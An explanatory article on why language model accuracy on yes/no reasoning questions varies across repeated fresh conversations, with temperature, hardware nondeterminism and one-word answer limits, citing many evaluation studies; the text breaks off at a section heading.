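# Repeated sampling and one-word answers in measuring language model accuracy on yes/no reasoning questions

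## What a yes/no accuracy score measures

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers test these models on questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Yes/no tests are easy to mark because each question has only two possible answers. But the score is harder to interpret, because a model can answer the same question differently in two new conversations, and its accuracy can shift when the instructions allow it only one word.

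### How a model arrives at "yes" or "no"

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models, so "yes" and "no" are each short enough to be a single token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software then draws one token and adds it to the text.

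Temperature controls how random this draw is. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software should always take the more likely token, here "yes", but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs at that setting.

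The probabilities depend on all the text in the model's context, including earlier turns of the conversation. The blog post *an ai odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same yes/no question, whether a change to a programming call could make a model reason more, and got opposite answers. The difference might come from the wording, the users' custom instructions or their conversation histories, and two replies are not enough to tell which. Testers therefore use clean-slate prompts, which means they ask each question in a new conversation without stored memory. Repeated sampling means asking the same question in several independent clean-slate prompts.

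A model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and every token of that text then influences the answer. Reasoning models do this by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that they generate internal reasoning tokens before the reply, and the programmer Armin Ronacher points out that these tokens are ordinary text, which the model has learned to write into a scratchpad before its final answer. On some current models, users cannot turn this reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list thinking as always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *model guidance* for GPT-6.1 Sol rules out the two lowest reasoning settings, "none" and "minimal".

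*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of simple logic about geometric figures. One of its yes/no questions, lightly reworded, is "If every triangle is green, must every green figure be a triangle?" The answer is no, because a green square would fit the premise but contradict the conclusion. Answering correctly requires no knowledge of the world, only attention to which group "every" applies to.

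### The per-question probability

Put the triangle question to a model a thousand times, each time in a clean-slate prompt, and it might answer "no" 700 times and "yes" 300 times. The chance that a model under fixed settings answers a given question correctly on one try is the per-question probability, p. Here it would be about 0.7. The model's accuracy on a test of N questions is the average of these probabilities:

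$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Nobody observes p directly in an ordinary test. A run, meaning one pass through all the questions with one answer to each, yields a 1 or a 0 per question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the observed score on question i as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the model's mean score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is a random part that averages out to zero. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) glosses the mean as the average the model would reach if someone asked it the same question infinitely often. For right-or-wrong marking, $x_i$ is simply $p_i$. With p = 0.7, a right answer carries a random part of +0.3 and a wrong one a random part of −0.7. The share of right answers in one run is thus an estimate of the accuracy and will usually miss it by some amount.

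One try reveals very little about a question with p = 0.7. It comes out right seven times in ten, but a right answer could also come from a question with p = 0.2. Ten tries reveal more, but the number of right answers still varies considerably. The most likely number is seven, which occurs only about 27% of the time. About 70% of sets of ten contain six, seven or eight right answers, and 15% contain five or fewer, which would make the model look no better than a coin toss. Conversely, a model that guesses at random gets seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time.

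*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data shows up in a model's outputs, follows this definition closely. It collects eleven answers to each multiple-choice question, takes the share that are correct as the per-question accuracy, and averages those shares over the test. The match is not exact because one of the eleven answers uses the most likely token at each step and the other ten use temperature 1, so the figure blends two settings. A majority vote would instead turn the eleven answers into one. On a yes/no question with p = 0.7, the majority of eleven independent answers is right about 92% of the time, but this is the accuracy of the voting procedure, and the model's next answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

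The definition specifies fixed settings because changing the temperature changes p. Miller gives an example with true/false questions that a model answers in one token. Suppose the per-question probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so that accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly on questions whose p was above one half and always answers incorrectly on those below it. Three quarters of the questions were above one half, so accuracy rises to 75% even though the model is the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Testers cannot always set the temperature on recent models. Anthropic notes that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets a temperature can return an error.

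An average also hides how the probabilities vary across questions. For example, two models could each have an expected accuracy of 70% on a test of 40 questions. If the first has p = 0.7 on every question, its expected score is 28, but roughly one run in four will fall below 25 or above 31. If the second has p = 1 on 28 questions and p = 0 on the other 12, it will score 28 every time. A single score of 28 could have come from either model.

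Real tests show the same contrast in milder form. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data. In the other, "Formal Fallacies", the models decide whether an argument is valid, so each question has two possible answers, like a yes/no question. Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models' answers to a given table problem were more consistent across repeated tries, and their performance varied more between problems. On Formal Fallacies, more of the variation came from the models' inconsistency on a single question.

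### What is special about two possible answers

A guesser that ignores the question scores 50% on average if the test has as many "yes" questions as "no" questions. If it answers "yes" with probability q, it gets a share q of the "yes" questions right and a share 1 − q of the "no" questions, and these average to one half for any q. On an unbalanced test, always giving the same answer can score slightly higher. In the triangle test, the answer to 55 of the 108 questions is "no", so Raganato and colleagues compare their models with a program that always answers "no" and scores 51%.

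The usable part of the scale therefore runs from 50% to 100%. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score 80% on a balanced yes/no test, but 64% if each question has ten options. This conversion between ability and score is only a rough guide, because real models seldom divide questions so neatly into solved and guessed, and many favour one answer (answer bias). A score far below 50% on a balanced test points to consistent mistakes, or to replies that the marking rule could not read as yes or no, rather than to guessing.

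A right answer to a yes/no question is also weak evidence of correct reasoning. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested this in late 2024 on models that are now old. They gave the models 300 short deduction problems, each with a candidate answer ("Is the answer ...?"), and asked for true or false. Trained students read the outputs and accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct. When the candidate was wrong, making "false" the right reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly on 97% of the problems but reasoned correctly on only 68%. It therefore gave the right answer with faulty reasoning on at least 29% of the problems.

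When the candidate answer is false, a model can easily reach the wrong conclusion and still be marked correct. Suppose a problem asks where an object is, the true answer is the kitchen, and the candidate is the garden. A model that wrongly concludes "the office" will still reject the garden, and its response will be marked correct. On the same problems, GPT-4o got 82% when they were asked as open questions with no candidate, and 68% when the candidate was the true answer. Its accuracy was highest when the candidate was false, the only format of the three in which a wrong conclusion could still be marked correct.

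Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give this as a reason to mark proofs step by step instead of marking final answers. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards and found that models often wrote proofs containing local errors that the same models rejected when shown the faulty step on its own. Judging a step and producing one are evidently different skills, and a yes/no question can test the first without the second. This is a defect when the score is used to measure the ability to reason a problem through, but not when the tester cares about judgement, for example in a model that screens arguments written by others.

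If the model replies at once and its first token is the answer, a tester can read p from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling. For the triangle question, a probability of 0.7 on the token "no" means that p is exactly 0.7 at the temperature to which that probability applies. Miller recommends this method wherever the probabilities are available and the model writes no chain of thought, because it removes the random part $\epsilon_i$.

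With a chain of thought the shortcut fails. The probability of "no" now depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, and p is an average over all the reasoning texts c it could have written:

$$p = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P(\text{right answer} \mid c)$$

Suppose 70% of the possible texts lead firmly to "no" and 30% lead firmly to "yes". p is still 0.7, but in any single run the probability of the "no" token is close to 0 or 1. That probability shows how firmly that text pointed to an answer, but gives almost no information about how often the model would reach it. For models that always think before replying, repeated sampling is the way to estimate p.

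### What the score is meant to tell

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that an accuracy score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions the test could have included. The two estimates are often close, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample of that population.

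*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. B is certainly better by two on these exact questions. But the difference is almost no evidence that B is better on similar questions in general, because another 100 questions from the same source would typically change either score by about five.

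Which of the two a tester should want depends partly on the purpose of the test. Anthropic argues that testers should care about the average over all possible questions, since that is what "skill" refers to. This seems right for most tests, because few people care about 108 particular sentences on coloured triangles. But Wang names cases where the exact questions matter, such as a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance, or a list of important unsolved problems. Another problem with the wider reading is that it treats the test as a random draw from a population that Miller himself calls hypothetical and unseen, and an author who hand-picks puzzles because they look tricky has not drawn at random. "Questions of this kind" then means questions that this author would have picked, which may be a narrower set than the test's title suggests.

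Someone who asks a model one question once wants to know whether that answer is right. If the question resembles those in the test, accuracy is a fair first guess at the chance that it is. But the question has its own p, which may be 0.99 or 0.2, and the user gets a single draw. The user's session also usually includes custom instructions or earlier conversation, which can move p away from anything the test measured, as in the case of the two colleagues. Averaging a hundred runs makes the tester's estimate steadier but doesn't change this user's chances. If a company instead asks every question eleven times and acts on the majority answer, its chance of being right on a question with p = 0.7 is 92%.

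## Why the same question gets different answers in fresh conversations

With a clean-slate prompt, the model has no access to earlier answers or stored memory. Testers get this by default when they use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a "20 questions" game for teaching people about AI, notes that the model keeps no memory between API calls.

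A fresh conversation does not control everything the model reads or every setting. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made 200 calls to each of several commercial models on 1 September 2026, with one message per call and no temperature setting. It lists the default settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them. One of the models, Sonar, also retrieves documents by default, so it could read different text each time it gets the same question. A provider might also store replies and resend one when the same question comes in again, which would make the model look more consistent than it is. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, avoided commercial services partly for this reason.

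Calculations with repeated sampling usually assume, as *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) states explicitly, that calls in fresh contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If so, each question has a single p, and every new answer adds information about it. This assumption describes random token choice well but is poorly suited to a service that stores replies or changes its model halfway through a test.

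### Random choice of tokens

At any temperature above 0, chance alone can change the answer. In a game of "20 questions", a user asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether an unnamed object was "relatively small" and then resampled the reply from the same point in the conversation. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. It justified one "yes" by calling the object compact enough to carry, and one "no" by calling it typically too large. With only 16 samples, the probability of a "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

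Raising the temperature makes the text vary much more but has less effect on accuracy. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, produced a new text in about 24% of runs at temperature 0 and in about 99% at 0.7. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which ran each task five times per setting, found more consistent answers at lower temperatures but no clear relation between temperature and accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an older Llama model on 20 questions, five times each, at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. No model's accuracy moved by more than two percentage points, or two answers out of a hundred. This would be expected if most questions had a p close to 0 or 1, because temperature would then have little effect on whether an answer is correct.

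The same study shows that a tester cannot assume the temperature setting works. At temperature 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the model produced an average of 3.2 different sequences per question.

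### Reasoning that branches

When a model reasons before it answers, much of the randomness in its answer arises well before the final "yes" or "no", at points where the reasoning could lead to either answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for these branching points in GPT-3.5, now a long-outdated model, and found single tokens after which one final answer suddenly became highly probable. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) mapped the branches in more detail in *Forking Fast*. They had a model write one chain of thought, taking the most likely token at every step. Then, at successive positions in that text, they tried every next token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text many times from each. The share of continuations ending in each answer shows how probable that answer was at that position.

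Across 100 multiple-choice questions and almost two billion tokens, they found that these shares stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed suddenly, sometimes after a single token. The answer therefore depended heavily on a few words and very little on most of the text.

Small samples hide this pattern. With 20 continuations per position, the shares jump up and down throughout the text, so real branching points are hard to tell from chance. Most of the jumps disappear with hundreds of continuations. Bigelow and colleagues tested only two small models, each with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and cut the continuations off at 1,536 tokens or fewer. It is still unknown whether much larger models with longer reasoning branch as rarely.

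### Different answers at temperature 0

If temperature 0 worked as intended, every p would be exactly 0 or 1. In practice, hosted models still give different answers to the same question because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In a format with three digits, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4, which is 1,253.4, is rounded to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model calculates its token probabilities from very long sums, so adding the same terms in a different order produces slightly different probabilities.

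The order changes because a server handles requests from many users together, in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, and when it is large, each core may do a whole sum by itself. Either method gives the same result every time for the same batch size, but users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Engineers often blamed the order on parallel hardware, whose cores may finish in an unpredictable sequence. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that this explanation was largely wrong. The company ran one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip and got identical results every time.

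To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the server down. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models, so testers who host their own model can use it.

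Rounding only matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a reply continued with "know", which had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another hardware set-up, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the reply continued with "have" instead. The gap between the two tokens changed by almost six percentage points. If a shift of that size is typical, a model that answers in one token and gives "yes" a probability of 84% will answer "yes" however busy the server is, while one that gives it 51% may alternate between "yes" and "no".

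A long chain of thought contains many more near-ties between tokens, and any of them may occur where the choice changes the rest of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. The standard deviation was below two percentage points for the two models that did not reason at length. When they used 32-bit numbers, which have more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on this test disappeared.

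### Ten identical runs of a yes/no task

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how this variation affects test scores. They tested five models that are now outdated (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B) on eight multiple-choice tasks, four from BIG-Bench Hard and four from the exam-style test MMLU. They ran each task ten times with the question alone and ten times with a few solved examples before it, always at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draw. According to the published version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), the runs took place in February 2025.

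Two measures track how often ten replies to the same question agree. TARr@10 is the share of questions on which all ten replies were identical character for character. TARa@10 is the share on which all ten gave the same answer, whatever the wording. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

One task, navigation, has only two answer options. Each of its 250 questions describes a series of movements and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. The table shows results for prompts that contain only the question, which is closer to a clean-slate prompt. The last column shows the agreement when the prompt also includes three solved examples.

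| Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs | Median accuracy | Right in at least one run | Same answer in all ten runs, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.4% | 61.6% | 64.8% | 67.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2% | 78.4% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2% | 54.0% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 96.0% |
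| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6% | 48.0% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 84.8% |

Llama 3 8B changed its answer at least once on 87 of the 250 questions, even at temperature 0. The 54% in its row is the score it would have got if it had answered all 87 wrong in the same run, and the 88% is the score if it had answered them all right. Scores from actual runs are much closer together because the model gets some of these questions right and others wrong in each run.

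The wording of the replies varied far more than the answers. GPT-4o wrote ten identical replies to only 15% of the questions, but gave the same answer ten times on 92%. Some of the disagreement between answers concerns format. Mixtral's answer changed on 22.4% of the questions, but it was right in some runs and wrong in others on only 18.0%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so on the other 4.4% (11 questions), the model presumably alternated between that answer and a reply the scoring program could not read.

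With solved examples in the prompt, all five models answered more consistently, and GPT-4o changed its answer on only one question. This may be because the examples led to shorter replies. Across all the tasks, Atil and colleagues found less agreement where replies were longer, although harder questions might cause both. They did not know why the hosted models varied at all, but suspected the techniques that providers use to serve many users quickly. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own chips without those techniques, which fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab published later.

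Later models still vary at temperature 0. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) had three Claude 4.5 models write the same piece of code 50 times in each of three formats. The 50 runs produced between 3 and 21 different files, depending on the model and format. The differences were superficial, and all files from the same model and format got the same score.

### Changes made by the provider

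Random draws, branching reasoning and server load make answers vary around a fixed p. A provider that replaces or retrains its model changes p itself, and may not announce it. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes this as a particular problem with closed models such as ChatGPT. Even if the model stays the same, new chips, drivers or software libraries can alter rounding, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A fixed seed offers little protection. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either do not offer one or do not keep results identical when their infrastructure changes.

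Testers can reduce this risk by working quickly and keeping records. The lottery study made all its calls within three minutes and stored the model name returned with each reply. But a name does not always identify a version. The study requested one model as "mistral-large-latest", and the replies came back under the same name, which does not show which version was used. If a tester spreads ten runs over two months, the average may mix several versions of a model, and more runs will not separate them.

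### Which questions vary

Answers vary much more on some questions than on others. Pinhanez and colleagues asked small and mid-sized open models every question in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, ten times at each of three temperatures. They called a model sure of its answer if at least nine of the ten answers were identical. In most of the experiments, they asked for the answer letter first and cut off the reply after three tokens, so reasoning could not affect the letter and nearly all the variation came from the random draw.

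In the later version, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), mid-sized models answered much more consistently than small ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered consistently on 98% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and 94% at temperature 1.0, while Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 79% to 50%. The Instruct model's accuracy hardly varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, even though it changed its answers to many questions. The version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training answered consistently on only 11% of the questions at temperature 1.0. The paper also cautions that the larger models may have seen some of the test questions in training.

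Nine out of ten is a looser standard than it may seem. Pinhanez and colleagues equate it with a success rate of 99%, but a yes/no question with p = 0.9 would also pass about 74% of the time, and one with p = 0.7 about 15% of the time. A coin flip would pass only 2% of the time. The rule therefore separates coin flips from steady questions quite well but cannot distinguish a p of 0.9 from a p of 0.99.

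More recent models also fail some questions consistently. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, calling each model five times for each version of a problem and requesting temperature 0. On average, a model's final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five calls. Each model attempted the plain version of every problem ten times, five of them with a request to explain the answer. All ten attempts failed in about a fifth of the model-problem pairs. Most of these problems call for a number or a formula, so the rates do not carry over directly to yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

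Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, notes that per-question probabilities of a correct answer generally cluster near 0 and 1. Ye also cautions that a question the model has never answered correctly may still have a small positive probability, p, of a correct answer. For example, if p = 0.2, the model has about an 11% chance of answering incorrectly ten times in a row.

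### Steady answers that are wrong

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong answers with high confidence on 18% of the MMLU-Redux questions at temperature 0.3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got about a third of the navigation questions wrong in all ten runs.

When asked in 2025 for a one-word answer to the question "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability close to 100%. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one, when Joe Biden was president, and would answer "no". On that reading, the probability p of a correct answer is close to 0, and asking the question in a thousand fresh conversations would produce the same wrong answer nearly every time.

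Small changes to such a question can turn a steady answer into an unsteady one. Asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 again wrongly said "yes" almost every time. When the date was changed to the 12th, the probability of "yes" fell to about 20%. One possible reason is that Pearl Harbor was attacked on 7 December 1941, which may make the model more likely to answer for that year. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, said "yes" about 50% of the time for both dates. These were informal trials with a handful of questions, so they show that such cases exist but give little indication of how common they are.

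Akimitsu's experiment shows on a larger scale that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Adding an irrelevant passage to the economics problems cut the accuracy of models with no reasoning mode from 44% to 30%, while their answers became slightly more consistent. The accuracy of models that reason by default fell from 67% to 55%, and their answers became slightly less consistent. Both changes in consistency were small, and only five of the models had no reasoning mode. Still, a tester who treated agreement as a sign of correctness would have trusted those models slightly more when they were less accurate.

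A model's chain of thought can show how it interpreted a question, which repeated one-word answers cannot. For example, a Gemini model answered "yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and its chain of thought showed that it had taken the question to mean any December in the species' history. The answer is correct on that reading, so the tester can see that it differs from the answer key because of how the question was interpreted.

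## What a one-word limit does to the model's reasoning

The navigation questions from the previous section ask whether a series of movements leads back to the start. A model that writes before it answers can note the position after each movement, much as a person would with pencil and paper. A model that must answer at once has to decide between "yes" and "no" without writing these positions down.

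To produce a token, a model passes the text through a fixed series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. A model with 80 layers has at most 80 successive stages of calculation before its first token, however hard the question is. It processes the words of the question in parallel, so a longer question adds calculation but not stages. Writing out intermediate steps does add stages, because each new token brings another pass through all the layers, and that pass can build on results already written, such as "after the second movement, two steps north". If the model writes "yes" and then explains itself, the stages added by the explanation come too late to affect the answer.

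Models can be much less accurate when they answer without first writing out their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought on 25 tasks, using two small models from 2024. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% with Qwen 2.5 7B, although it lowered accuracy on some tasks.

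But a wrong direct answer doesn't prove that the model couldn't do the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas also altered the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. For each question, they compared states that had led to the right answer with states that had not, and used the difference to rotate the direct prompt's last hidden state once, before the reply began. Direct accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, higher than with chain of thought, using about a tenth as many tokens. The method can't be used on new questions, because finding the rotation requires the right answer. Some of the gain may also come from pushing the model towards that answer. Still, the result suggests that the models could often finish the task in a few tokens if they started from a better hidden state.

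A model's answer does not always come from the reasoning it writes first. In an experiment from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal state towards "yes" while it worked on a yes/no question about sport. The model changed its answer to "yes", and its chain of thought supported this with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Chain of thought still raised accuracy on these sport questions by 7 to 11 percentage points in all five small 2024 models tested, but it made almost no difference to four of them on a test of social reasoning.

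Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and that some changes to their architecture also increase it.

### Four ways to get an answer

A model can produce a yes/no answer in at least four ways, which leave it different amounts of room to reason. Papers often treat "direct answers" or "no reasoning" as a single condition despite these differences.

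| Condition | What the tester does | Where the model can reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply | Asks the question and sets no limit | In the reply itself |
| Requested direct answer | Asks for the answer alone | In the reply, if the model ignores the request |
| Forced direct answer | Starts the reply and stops the model after a few tokens | Only in the calculation behind those tokens |
| One word after hidden reasoning | Lets a reasoning model think, but asks it for a one-word reply | In reasoning tokens that the user may never see |

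Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. Only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the testers asked for the final answer, showed examples that contained only answers, or gave no instruction, and the model could write an answer of any length.

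A model can still reason in its ordinary reply when its reasoning mode is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, wrote out at least one step of reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics problems.

When users cannot turn off a model's reasoning, a one-word limit applies only to the visible reply. The model still reasons before answering, even if the prompt tells it not to think. When Lei and colleagues counted signals of hidden reasoning as well as visible text, Gemini 3 Flash, whose lowest reasoning setting is "minimal", never gave a bare answer.

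Models can easily follow a one-word limit when the prompt requires no reasoning. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models replied to prompts like "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and only 0.3% of the answers came from replies of several words. Models ignore the limit much more often when they have to work out the answer. In a study by Ariel and colleagues, models were more likely to write long replies to mathematics problems that other models found harder.

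The limit can also favor answers that fit in one word. When asked to name a painter in one word, Parikh's models most often chose Picasso, but without the limit they most often chose Vincent van Gogh. The limit doesn't favor "yes" over "no", since each is one word, but it favors both over "it depends", which a careful reader might give as the answer to an ambiguous question like the one about Barack Obama in December.

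### Yes/no questions under stricter instructions

Lei and colleagues provide the most detailed results for yes/no questions. They tested six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their yes/no questions came from BoolQ, which tests understanding of a passage, and StrategyQA, which requires the model to find and combine facts itself to answer questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The models also answered multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems. All the tests used temperature 0 where the service allowed it.

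The researchers turned the models' thinking off and made the instructions progressively stricter. They began with no further instruction, then allowed a short lead-in but no explanation, and finally told the models to "give the final answer directly without any reasoning". Average accuracy on the yes/no questions stayed near 85% throughout. Between the mildest and the strictest instruction, no model's accuracy on either test changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

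The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of the three Qwen3 models, which have 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters. It includes two conditions in which the models did reason.

| Condition | BoolQ, 4B | BoolQ, 32B | BoolQ, 235B | StrategyQA, 4B | StrategyQA, 32B | StrategyQA, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Thinking off, "Think step by step" | 85.6 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
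| Thinking off, no further instruction | 85.9 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 75.4 |
| Thinking off, short lead-in allowed | 85.9 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Thinking off, answer only | 86.1 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

The steady 85% doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant for yes/no questions, because the replies contained little visible reasoning for the stricter instructions to remove. With thinking off and no further instruction, Qwen3-32B already gave a bare answer to every yes/no question, and only about 5% of replies across all six models contained a visible step of reasoning. Comparing accuracy with thinking on and off does test the effect of reasoning. On StrategyQA, turning thinking off lowered the three models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. On BoolQ, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 1.5 points and slightly raised that of the other two.

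This difference probably arises because BoolQ mostly requires a model to find the relevant statement in a passage it has just read, while StrategyQA requires it to combine several facts to reach a conclusion. Adding an instruction to think step by step, with the thinking mode still off, recovered about 40% to 75% of the loss on StrategyQA.

The two smaller models' scores with thinking on may be slightly too low, because their replies were limited to 4,096 tokens. On the MATH test's competition problems, both scored about 13 points lower with thinking on than off, which suggests that the limit often cut off their reasoning. Reasoning on yes/no questions was shorter, so the limit should have less effect there.

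Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions in different formats, turning multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into yes/no questions by proposing an answer, for example "Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?" Here, the yes/no format protected accuracy much less. With thinking off but no other limit, Qwen3-4B got 81.2% right and usually wrote some text before its answer. When told to give the answer alone, it nearly always did so, and its accuracy fell to 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 69.6%.

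The larger model's accuracy fell less partly because it had already given bare answers to 62.5% of the rewritten questions, compared with 12.1% for the smaller model. If those bare answers stayed as accurate as before, each model lost about 25 percentage points on the questions where the instruction removed its text. A one-word limit can therefore affect a test of yes/no reasoning questions the way it affects BoolQ or the way it affects these calculations, and the number of possible answers doesn't determine which.

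### Losses on open-ended questions

The same instruction lowers accuracy far more on open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking can be fully switched off, average accuracy on the open-ended mathematics problems fell by about 15 percentage points between the mildest and the strictest instruction, even though the models still wrote out some reasoning in most of their replies.

That average includes both models that followed the instruction and models that did not. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen3-4B never followed the strict instruction and scored 90.0%. Qwen3-32B gave only an answer on 93% of the same problems and scored 44.4%, down from 93.4%. The smaller model scored about twice as high, but it was still reasoning, so the two scores don't show which model is better at mathematics without reasoning.

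Guessing explains part of the contrast with yes/no questions, because it gets half of them right but almost none of the open-ended ones. On the rewritten questions, the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 9.3 points in the yes/no version and 12.2 points in the open-ended version. If we roughly assume that a model either solves a yes/no question or tosses a coin, a 9.3-point drop in accuracy means that the share of questions it solved fell by about 19 points, a loss at least as large as in the open-ended version.

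### When the tester starts the reply

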